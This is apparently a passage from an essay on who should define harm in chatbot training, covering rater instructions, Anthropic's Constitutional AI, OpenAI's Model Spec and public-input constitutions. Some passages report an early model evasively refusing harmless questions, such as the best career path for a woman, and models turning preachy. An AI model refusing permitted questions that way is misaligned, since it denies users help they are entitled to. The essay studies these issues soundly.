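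| LaMDA (Google) | Research team, following company principles | 22 safety objectives | US workers from a vendor, with attention to varied backgrounds; an expert reference set for quality checks | Three |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | Researchers, with published taxonomies and a legal expert | 12 harm rules among 23 rules | UK-based native English speakers with a degree, who also had to pass comprehension checks | Usually one; two in a separate experiment |

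### Where the raters still decided

OpenAI's guidance on trade-offs is detailed but still requires judgement. In the final evaluation, raters should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. But they should choose the more helpful one if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as therapy or legal advice. The instructions do not specify whether the directions in the lock-picking case are slightly or seriously more harmful than the refusal, so someone has to decide.

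For borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". This is a question about the rater's own preferences as a customer, so a rater trying to imitate OpenAI's researchers would have misread it. The guidance ends by telling raters to "use your best judgment". The definition of harmlessness explains harm partly in terms of "social harm", so raters also needed some prior idea of what that is.

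Narrower rules leave raters less latitude, but still some. One of Sparrow's rules forbids statements that communicate bias "in subtle ways", and raters often disagreed about whether the model had broken it. Glaese and colleagues also wrote a catch-all rule against language that "can reasonably be considered harassment or hateful", so that raters could flag hateful language the other rules did not cover.

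Raters could go beyond the harms that the developer had written down. In one experiment, they attacked Sparrow's baseline model under a general rule against harm. At least 19 of the 566 conversations, only about 3%, exposed harms that none of the specific rules covered, all of them involving hazardous information or misinformation.

Sparrow's raters also influenced the model through a separate task, in which they picked the reply they thought best. Many of them had never worked on the rules and may unknowingly have chosen replies that broke them. When DeepMind trained a model on these preferences alone, people liked its answers much more, but it broke the rules more often. Adding a reward for following the rules reduced violations. Without that reward, the raters' choices would have produced a different chatbot from the one DeepMind wanted, which is evidence that the raters had preferences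 of their own and that DeepMind could override them.

The view also assumes that developers already have a judgement for raters to carry out. Glaese and colleagues reproduce their own discussion of a conversation in which a user asks Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, a second pointed out that it had not, and the first agreed. Another then noticed that Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male" instead of making clear that it had no gender. The four researchers needed a discussion to evaluate this one reply, so a rater working alone would have no ready judgement of theirs to apply.

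Of the four projects, Anthropic's HH project fits this view least well. The researchers had largely disclaimed their own judgement, but daily Slack contact with raters brought it into the project. When the researchers later compared their own choices with raters' labels, the two matched only about 63% of the time, so if the Slack conversations were meant to make raters judge as the researchers did, they did not work very well.

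A defender of the view can reply that raters could use discretion without having authority over the company, just as judges interpret vague statutes while the legislature keeps the power to change the law. The comparison accurately describes who had the right to decide, because nobody had given these raters any standing to overrule the company, which could discard any label it disliked. But it is less accurate about who decided in practice. OpenAI trained its reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and most of the comparisons had only one labeller each. Researchers cannot overrule labels they never look at, so where the instructions gave no answer, a contractor's opinion was usually used to train the model without review.

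### Appearing to hand over responsibility

If raters carry out a developer's judgement, the developer is answerable for the result. Coyne sees this as an advantage, because somebody is clearly responsible for the harm a model does. He also sees a drawback in giving a small and arbitrary group of designers power over matters that affect everyone else.

Coyne's more serious charge is against developers who describe one arrangement and operate another. A developer that relies on raters as independent experts, or as representatives of the public, has a reason not to interfere with their labels, and can say with some justification that part of the responsibility lies elsewhere. If it has in fact screened raters for agreement, instructed them in detail and corrected their mistakes, it can no longer justifiably say this, but the public may still believe it. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering",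 adapting the term "agency laundering" from Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham.

If critics complained that a company's chatbot refused to discuss contraception, the company might reply that human raters preferred the refusals. That reply would be relevant if the raters had judged freely, but misleading if their instructions had told them to treat sexual topics as harmful, because the company would then be presenting its own policy as the raters' opinion.

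None of the four projects clearly hid its developers' role. OpenAI's researchers named themselves as a source of the model's preferences, and said that they had aligned it to a specific group of people rather than to any broader notion of "human values". DeepMind's researchers said openly that they wrote the rules. The paper by Thoppilan and colleagues at Google is more open to this criticism, because its summary refers to making replies consistent with "a set of human values", and one has to read further to learn that a Google team chose them. But the researchers also say that they developed the objectives for an American context and that nobody should treat them as universal.

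Anthropic came closest to laundering in form, because of the Slack channel, but Coyne does not accuse it of that. This seems fair, because the researchers disclosed the channel and many raters kept disagreeing with them. The risk of laundering grows when someone summarizes such a paper as "humans decided what was harmful", which leaves out the people who wrote the task.

Disclosing who decided what counts as harm does not show that they had a right to decide it. Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming that researchers, raters or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences. Glaese and colleagues warned that a developer could use their method to enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. They said someone would have to decide who controls the rules, whether the people affected share in that control, and whether those people can see which rules are in force.

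## The view that written rules are a better authority than raters

In December 2022, eight months after the HH paper, Anthropic's researchers described a chatbot they had trained to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead had a language model compare the answers using a short list of written principles. They called the list a constitution partly to emphasize that anyone who builds a general AI system chooses some principles to govern it, even if these stay "hidden or implicit".

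Supporters of written rules argue that raters' labels also contain a standard of harm, but it is scattered over tens of thousands of choices and nobody ever agreed to it as a whole. If a developer writes its standard down, other people can read it and object to it. On this view, the written rules should be the final authority, and the contractors or machines that apply them should add as little as possible.

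### Why Anthropic stopped asking raters about harm

The researchers gave four reasons, two of them about efficiency. As models match or exceed people at more tasks, people will not be able to check everything, so the researchers wanted to concentrate human effort on a small amount of careful guidance. They also wanted to change a model's objective without collecting new labels.

The researchers used this second advantage during the project, when models trained for too long became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, and the models' behaviour seemed to improve. With raters, they would have had to write new instructions and pay for new comparisons.

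Another reason for using written rules was transparency, since anyone can read a page of principles. Anthropic had published its HH labels, but Bai, Kadavath and colleagues thought that "no one can feasibly understand or summarize" the combined effect of so many.

The remaining reason was the earlier model's evasiveness, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues blamed on their raters, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful messages. That model, trained on raters' harm labels, said it was unable to respond when the researchers asked what the best career path was for a woman, and gave much the same reply when they asked why so many Black and Brown people are in prison. The model trained on written principles answered both questions.

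This is only partly fair to the raters. In a footnote, the researchers allow that the problem may have come from asking raters to pick the more harmful answer instead of the less harmful one. For the new paper's evaluations, they told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Raters following the old instructions had scored the model trained on harm labels as far more harmless than a model trained only to be helpful. The gap was much smaller in the new evaluations, and the researchers thought the changed instructions were the likely cause.

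Raters could probably have trained a less evasive model if asked to, but Anthropic did not try this. The harm labels behind its comparison model came from the earlier period, so the experiment changed both who judged harm and what the judge had to look for. It shows that written principles can produce a harmless model that still engages with difficult questions, but it does not show that raters' moral sense was the obstacle to producing one.

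### Critique, revision and a random draw

The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a message that someone wrote to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then add a prewritten request to identify how the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique saying that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers use a second prewritten request to ask for a new version without the harmful content, and the model advises against hacking.

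The researchers ran this cycle four times for each message. Each time, they drew one of 16 principles at random, so one round might concern crime and the next sexism or suitability for children. They then trained a fresh language model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In a sample about shoplifting, the random draw of principles determined whether the final answer mentioned the law. The first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. In the third round, the critique called for more emphasis on theft being illegal, so the new version opened with the law and ended by asking the user not to commit a crime. In the fourth, the critique objected that this might be too intense for young children, and the final version left the law out. The two principles conflicted, and the one drawn last prevailed without anyone having decided that it should.

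In the second stage, a "feedback model" replaces the rater. The newly trained model writes two answers to each message, and the researchers show both to the feedback model with one principle drawn at random from another list of 16. The feedback model then completes the sentence "The answer is" with A or B. The rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

A rater's choice entered training as all or nothing, whereas the feedback model supplies a probability. If it gives the refusal in the lock-picking case a probability of 85%, the label is 0.85. In some experiments, the researchers had the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing, which drove nearly all the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 60% corresponds to a reward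 gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, which was therefore the largest gap a label could specify, however one-sided the case. This limit is a decision about how much harm should count, but it isn't in the constitution.

The principles are brief and often overlap. Under one, the feedback model chooses the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and under another, the one that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Twelve of the 16 principles in the second list use the word "harm" or a word built on it. Some add examples such as racism or physical harm, but none defines the word. The feedback model had to rely on the sense it had picked up from its training text, much as Anthropic's raters had relied on their own.

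The principles also have no order of priority, so a concern gets more weight when more principles mention it. In the lock-picking case, the principle about illegal activity favours the refusal, while the one about choosing the more friendly and amiable answer might favour cheerful directions. Suppose that twelve of the 16 principles favour the refusal, four favour the directions, and the feedback model always gives its choice a probability of 100%. The average label is then 75%, which gives a reward gap of ln(3), or about 1.10. If someone adds four more principles about friendliness, the average falls to 60% and the gap to 0.41, although every rule about crime is still in place.

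Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and contrasted this with the more careful design of Sparrow's rules. They thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop such principles, and that developers should adapt them to where and how people would use a model. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it means that the first well-known constitution for a chatbot had no better claim to authority than the raters' labels it replaced, except that people could easily read it.

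### What people still did

Written principles replaced one part of the raters' work, the comparisons of harm used for training. People continued to supply most of the other human input:

| Part of the process | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons for the reward model | Raters (135,296) |
| Harmlessness comparisons for the reward model | A language model applying written principles (182,831) |
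| Messages designed to provoke harm | Raters (42,496) and a language model (140,335) |
| The model that wrote critiques and revisions | Anthropic, using raters' helpfulness labels |
| Scores used to check whether revisions were less harmful | A reward model trained only on human labels |
| Final comparisons between finished chatbots | Raters hired through the vendor Surge AI (8,135 on harm and 10,274 on helpfulness) |

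Raters no longer decided what the model learned about harm, but they still judged whether it had learned the right thing. The instruction they followed reflected the researchers' dislike of evasive answers.

The researchers also used their own judgments as a standard. To find out whether a language model was fit to judge harm, they tested it on 438 pairs of answers that they had written and ranked. The largest models scored nearly as well as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A high score means agreement with Anthropic's staff, who also wrote the principles.

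People can also apply written rules, as DeepMind's raters did when they judged Sparrow. Coyne, writing in 2026, still describes training on human feedback as the dominant way of aligning language models after their initial training. His three roles for raters help show what a developer loses by replacing them with an AI grader. If the raters were an extension of the developer, it loses little, because a machine that applies company policy consistently does the same job at lower cost. If they were evidence of what a community finds offensive, the grader has to be able to predict the community's reaction, and someone would need to check that it can. If they had authority, the grader cannot have the same authority, because a language model is not a randomly chosen member of the public.

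The change also spared people some unpleasant work. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues mention that developers may no longer need "an army of human red teamers" to coax abuse out of chatbots. But the researchers worried that developers who need less human feedback might release systems that few people had observed closely, and that automating supervision could obscure how decisions came about.

### The rules in 2026

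OpenAI and Anthropic now both publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both use them in training.

OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs give input. People outside the company can respond through feedback forms and published criticism, and OpenAI also gathers public input through a programme it calls collective alignment. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the text four times between September 2025 and August 2026, and some of the September changes came from that programme.

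The main device in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a ranking of instructions. In the October 2025 version, "root" rules come first and nobody can override them. Below them come system rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that the context can override. A root rule forbids the model from helping a user make a bomb. If a user asks the model to insult them for fun, it should usually comply, because the policy against abuse ranks lower than a user's request.

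OpenAI says that it trains its models to follow the principles in the document, that different kinds of behaviour need different techniques, and that its public models do not yet fully match the document. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do.

Anthropic's constitution has grown from a page or two of instructions into a document of about 20,000 words. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its use in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Amanda Askell heads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, another Anthropic employee, also helped write the document. He gave a talk on writing AI constitutions at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself and not for the company (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk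 on writing AI constitutions*).

Willison (2026) recounts how the public first saw the text by accident in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training, and in January 2026 the company published the full constitution and gave up nearly all copyright in it. In the acknowledgements, Anthropic names fifteen outside people who helped review the text, two of them Catholic clergy. Written rules can be made public, but the developer still has to publish them, and for a time users of a widely available model had no official way to read the standard it had been trained on.

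### A standard that people can argue with

The argument for the legitimacy of written rules is strongest where labels would hide a disagreement. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the model should write the plan, and would violate the rules by insisting that the user first justify the business ethically. Many people would disagree, since tobacco kills a large share of those who use it as intended. But they can read the example and explain why they think OpenAI's decision is wrong. If a few raters had marked such plans as harmful in 2022, OpenAI's chatbot might have become reluctant to write them, and nobody outside the company would have known why.

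OpenAI argues that even a sufficiently intelligent model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe. It says that intelligence does not settle which values should give way when they conflict, and that with only that instruction, people would have no means of debating, for instance, what the model should refuse. The same objection applies to raters given one-line instructions, because the public cannot tell which trade-offs they made, however good their judgement.

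Rules are also easier to amend. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its rules discouraging replies likely to isolate users from other people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. A developer that depended on raters' intuitions would have had to hope they noticed this harm or tell them to look for it, which would itself be a kind of rule. Because OpenAI's change is in writing, anyone can compare the old version with the new one.

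Finally, publishing a rule makes clear who is responsible for it. Coyne worried about responsibility laundering, in which a company could attribute its own policy to its raters. OpenAI cannot easily do that with a policy it has published under its own name. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl and colleagues warn of a newer version of the problem, "alignment-washing", in which a developer's alignment process gives a false impression of ethical compliance. A company could point to admirable principles while its model did something else. Published principles at least make the mismatch detectable, and OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios meant to show where its models depart from the text.

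### A few employees and a company's interests

Employees write these documents. Users did not choose them and cannot remove them, and the employees still make the decision when they invite fifteen reviewers or offer a feedback form. A 20,000-word constitution is no better authorised or more representative than the judgments of 40 contractors, and is possibly worse, since its writers are an even less ordinary group of people. The writers could still be more competent, if people who spend months on a question judge it better than people paid to compare answers quickly.

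OpenAI has an answer to part of this. It says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only instructions that served its own idea of the social good, so it keeps the fixed rules few and leaves the rest to developers and users. This reduces its power over individual conversations. But deciding what is fixed and what is adjustable is itself a moral decision, as the tobacco example shows, and most people never change a default.

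Being able to amend rules can also serve the company more than the public. A company can rewrite a principle in an afternoon, while shifting the intuitions of hundreds of raters would be slow and hard to hide from them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would like Anthropic to promise that it will at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and will say so publicly if it overrules either. The public notice would be useful, but the proposal is a modest check on the company because Askell works for Anthropic and Claude is its product.

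OpenAI's document openly takes the company's commercial interests into account. One of the three goals at the start of the October 2025 version is to maintain the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". An answer can embarrass OpenAI without hurting anyone, and a refusal that protects the company may deprive a user of something useful. OpenAI says these goals are not direct instructions to the model but should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the text. The company's interests can therefore count most in borderline cases, which are also the cases where people disagree about harm.

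OpenAI says it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue, or for time spent on the site that does not benefit the user. Commercial interest was also present in 2022, when companies selected the raters and wrote the questions, and readers can object to the "license to operate" goal only because OpenAI published it. Anthropic has been more exposed to commercial pressure since its shares began trading in November 2026. McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expect this to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. A written constitution would make some retreats from that commitment visible, but it would not prevent them.

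### Who decides when the rules run out

Supporters of written rules assume that the rules determine most judgments. To test this, Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much discretion a set of principles leaves to annotators, human or machine. They compare annotators to judges interpreting the law.

They distinguish three situations for any pair of answers and any list of principles. In consensus, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, so the annotator has nothing to decide. In conflict, two principles favour different answers and the annotator must choose. In indifference, no principle favours either answer and the annotator can pick freely. The lock-picking pair is a case of conflict if the list contains "be helpful" and "don't help with illegal activity", but a case of indifference if it contains only "avoid racism".

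Better drafting can change where discretion is needed but can't easily remove it. Adding principles covers more pairs of responses but creates more conflicts between principles, and narrowing the principles to reduce those conflicts leaves more pairs uncovered.

The researchers then built measures of how annotators use their discretion:

- Arbitrariness is the share of consensus cases in which an annotator who has a preference chooses the answer that the principles count against.
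- Supremacy is how often an annotator sides with one principle over another when the two conflict.
- Priority turns these results into a single ranking of principles, with the same formula that links reward scores to choices. If an annotator sides with "avoid cruelty" over "be helpful" in 80 conflicts out of 100, the gap between the two is ln(80/20), or about 1.39.
- Discrepancy is the share of all pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings and 100% for reversed ones, and two random rankings would differ by 50% on average.

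They applied these measures to the harmlessness part of the HH dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a later safety dataset. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public helped write a constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured. The table gives results for the human raters, for reward models and chatbots that the researchers trained on the raters' choices, and for three commercial models, all since superseded.

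| Judge | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with raters, HH | Discrepancy with raters, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
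| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The choice of authority mattered. Even where the principles all pointed the same way, following them as GPT-4o applied them would have reversed 28.9% of the labels from Anthropic's raters. Buyl and colleagues treat this figure as a sign that annotators often use their power arbitrarily. That is too strong, because the raters had never seen these principles, which other people wrote afterwards. A "consensus" may also consist of one principle that GPT-4o labeled relevant and 20 that it did not. Anthropic's own researchers had often disagreed with the raters too, so a mismatch of this size with an outside standard is unsurprising.

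GPT-4o's own score of under 1% is almost useless as evidence about its fairness, because the researchers were comparing GPT-4o with itself. They acknowledge this problem, and that deciding whether an answer is cruel, for example, also takes discretion.

The discrepancy figures are a better test of the claim that rules settle what counts as harm. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 35% means GPT-4o and the HH raters ordered about 74 pairs differently. The raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The commercial models tended to put supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. DeepSeek-V3's ranking was no closer to the HH raters' than a random one would be. A developer could give the same list to raters and to each of these models and get a different standard of harm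 from each.

The reward models reproduced the raters' priorities fairly well, but the chatbots trained with them did not. For both Llama-3 and Mistral-7B, the gap between the model's priorities and the raters' was about the same after RLHF as before, within the margin of error. These were small models, and the researchers measured their priorities by asking them to compare answers, which may not show the priorities they follow when writing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whoever controls the labels controls the finished model.

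Someone who favours rules can point out that conflicts arose in only 15–20% of the pairs, and that a developer can do more about them than supply an unranked list. OpenAI ranks instructions, which settles many conflicts in advance, and its model should default to inaction if two root rules conflict. For grey areas, OpenAI adds lists of considerations and worked examples, though it admits that no single mechanical rule will do. This approach leaves much less to chance than Anthropic's random draw in 2022.

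The model decides what remains, which makes the comparison with judges awkward for defenders of written rules. Judges work through one case at a time, and others can correct a bad precedent before it spreads, whereas a model repeats its reading of a rule across millions of conversations at once. Judges also give reasons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues hoped that written critiques would do something similar for AI decisions, but found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revised answer was an improvement. Readers could see which principle the model had applied, but could not rely on the critiques to explain why the answer had changed.

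## The view that only a representative public could have authority

On this view, neither raters nor the employees who write a model's rules have the authority to settle contested questions of harm for everyone, however good their judgement, because the people who use the model did not choose them. Only a group that represents the public could settle such questions, and the developer would have to follow the group's decisions even when it disagreed with them.

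Coyne develops this view as the last of his three roles for raters. He does not think the early projects at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind put it into practice, so it serves mainly as a standard for criticizing them.

### From one contractor to a "mini-legislature"

Coyne starts with a single rater. Philosophers have several accounts of how one person comes to have authority over another, based on consent, fairness, the value of what obedience achieves, or democratic representation. None of them fits someone who took a labelling job on Upwork. If that person marks a joke about religion as harmful, the developer may learn something from the label, but it has no duty to follow it just because that person chose it.

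A group drawn at random, or matched to the population, has a better claim to authority. Coyne points to philosophers such as Alexander Guerrero, who argue for choosing political representatives by lot instead of electing them. If a lottery can give people the authority to make laws, it can presumably also give them the authority to decide what a chatbot refuses to say. Coyne admits that people recoil from the idea of one randomly chosen stranger having much authority over them, but says the idea is easier to accept when a representative group holds that authority.

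Arithmetic gives this appeal to intuition some support. Suppose the public splits 60–40 on whether a chatbot should explain lock-picking. One randomly chosen person will hold the minority view 40% of the time. A majority of three randomly chosen people will hold it 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. A large random panel will therefore nearly always decide as the whole public would, which nobody can expect of one person or a few prolific contractors.

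The developer must also agree to be bound. Developers seldom say this outright, so Coyne would look for their consent in how they set up the raters' role and word the task. He calls the group a "mini-legislature", whose decisions always give the developer a reason to change the model. When the group rules on harm, it must apply some reasonable idea of harm, so it could not, for example, ban praise of a rival football club.

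One objection is that raters who mark an answer as harmful are reporting a belief, which is only evidence. Coyne replies that raters are more accurately described as making a decision when a case is hard and the question is open-ended, such as which answer they would prefer. Panel members might still feel torn between finding the truth and speaking for people like themselves. Coyne responds with Estlund's example of the jury, whose authority rests on both accuracy and random selection.

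Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point for combining votes. He thinks people have more reason to accept defeat when there are many votes on different issues, since they may win the next one. A minority that loses every time has less reason to accept the result, and some people think such groups should have more influence than their numbers would give them.

### Which questions need the public

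Coyne does not want a public panel to decide everything. He sorts questions by the kind of standard that could settle them:

| Question | Coyne's example | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developer, perhaps with evidence of what customers like |
| Factual accuracy | Is this medication dose correct? | People who know the facts |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | The developer, guided by evidence of the community's standards |
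| Political controversy | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | A representative group with authority |

Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won the election, but argues that a chatbot's refusal to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so the public should have a binding say. This is awkward because a majority could then instruct a chatbot to withhold a well-established fact. Someone who cares about competence as well as representation might prefer to treat the question as factual and keep the panel for conflicts of value.

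The word "harmful" covers most rows of this table. In Anthropic's red-teaming data, whether a recipe is dangerous is a question of fact, while whether a remark is insulting depends on community standards. Under Coyne's scheme, the 2022 raters would have needed public authority for only some of their judgments, mainly those on political and moral controversies. He therefore recommends splitting a value like harmlessness into separate questions and collecting labels differently for each. Someone must then decide how much each question counts, and Coyne leaves open who that should be.

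### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to replace Anthropic's list of principles with one from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, aiming to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. A March 2023 survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

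Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and required 30 votes before anyone could add a new one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes.

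The researchers did not simply keep the most popular ones. Polis sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score for a statement, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

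A statement that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group support scores 0.475. It would fail because the effective cut-off was 0.723, even though about 79% of all participants agree with it. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes. The formula therefore requires more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. It protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but not a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

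The researchers set the cut-off to match Anthropic's constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas, partly because they expected training to work better on a list of similar length. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they reached that number, then merged overlapping statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

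The two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness.

| Test | Model with public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
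|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, in Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test for stereotypes. The two also handled some controversial questions differently. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

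The Elo scores come from paid raters who compared the models in conversation. The 22-point gap on harm is barely statistically significant and means that one model would win about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call the score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table. Either way, public input did not make the model noticeably worse.

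The experiment is less informative about contested questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) reports that the two opinion groups disagreed about whether the AI should prioritise marginalised communities, correct historical injustices, or put the common good above individual rights. A statement cannot score above 0.5 if half of either group declines to support it, so the formula filters out this kind of dispute. But Coyne thinks the public's authority matters most on these questions. The participants' constitution left them to the model, along with any conflicts between the principles that passed.

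*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the process offers no formal guarantees, and suggests choosing a constitution through an election with several winners, with values as the candidates. Some voting rules for such elections guarantee every sufficiently large group a share of the winners. A constitution chosen this way would include principles that many people reject. It would arguably reflect a divided public more accurately but be harder for a model to follow.

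### OpenAI's survey of its own rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people judged answers instead of writing principles. The company recruited about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI chose prompts that people might reasonably disagree about and showed four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers by their own preference, gave reasons, scored a set of criteria and wrote criteria of their own. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts.

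To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure depends on how the model read the document, and OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that reading. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned from raters.

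The researchers turned disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this.

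OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not adopt two other preferences, one for political content tailored to particular audiences and one for erotica for adults. It had a serious reason for caution about tailored political content, because participants had judged one conversation at a time, and a reply that looks harmless on its own could become mass manipulation if a campaign requested millions of them.

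OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that no user can switch off. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

In the follow-up *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated or written, covering 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the model to discuss Islam or patriarchal power. The researchers released the full list and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the group's dominant views.

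Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. The scores matched an individual's preference between two answers a little over 60% of the time and the group's combined ordering on about 75% of pairs, so the criteria predict group preferences better than individual ones. They state that the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI, and may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

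### Advice that a company may ignore

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder. At the bottom, officials stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. In the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, they inform and consult people but need not act on what they hear. At the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. In *Living constitutions* (2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues apply the ladder to AI and argue that anyone proposing public input should specify which rung it occupies. They see consultation as legitimate but as serving a different purpose from a binding vote.

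OpenAI's study belongs in the middle of the ladder. The company asked for views and changed its rules in response, but kept the final decision for itself. On Coyne's account, participants in such a study supply evidence but have no authority, because OpenAI had not agreed to be bound by their views. A participant whose preference OpenAI rejected therefore cannot complain that the company broke an agreement.

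Collective Constitutional AI is harder to classify. After the vote, the researchers let a formula choose the principles instead of picking the ones they liked, so the American participants had more control and largely determined the constitution of one model. But that model mattered less because it was experimental, and Huang and colleagues report no promise by Anthropic to use the result in its products.

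Consultation can still help a company do better on some of the six tests of legitimacy. OpenAI published its participants' responses, so outsiders can check where its rules depart from them and ask why. A developer could also make advice binding by promising beforehand to follow it, as the British government did with the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which was legally only advisory. OpenAI made no such promise about its survey.

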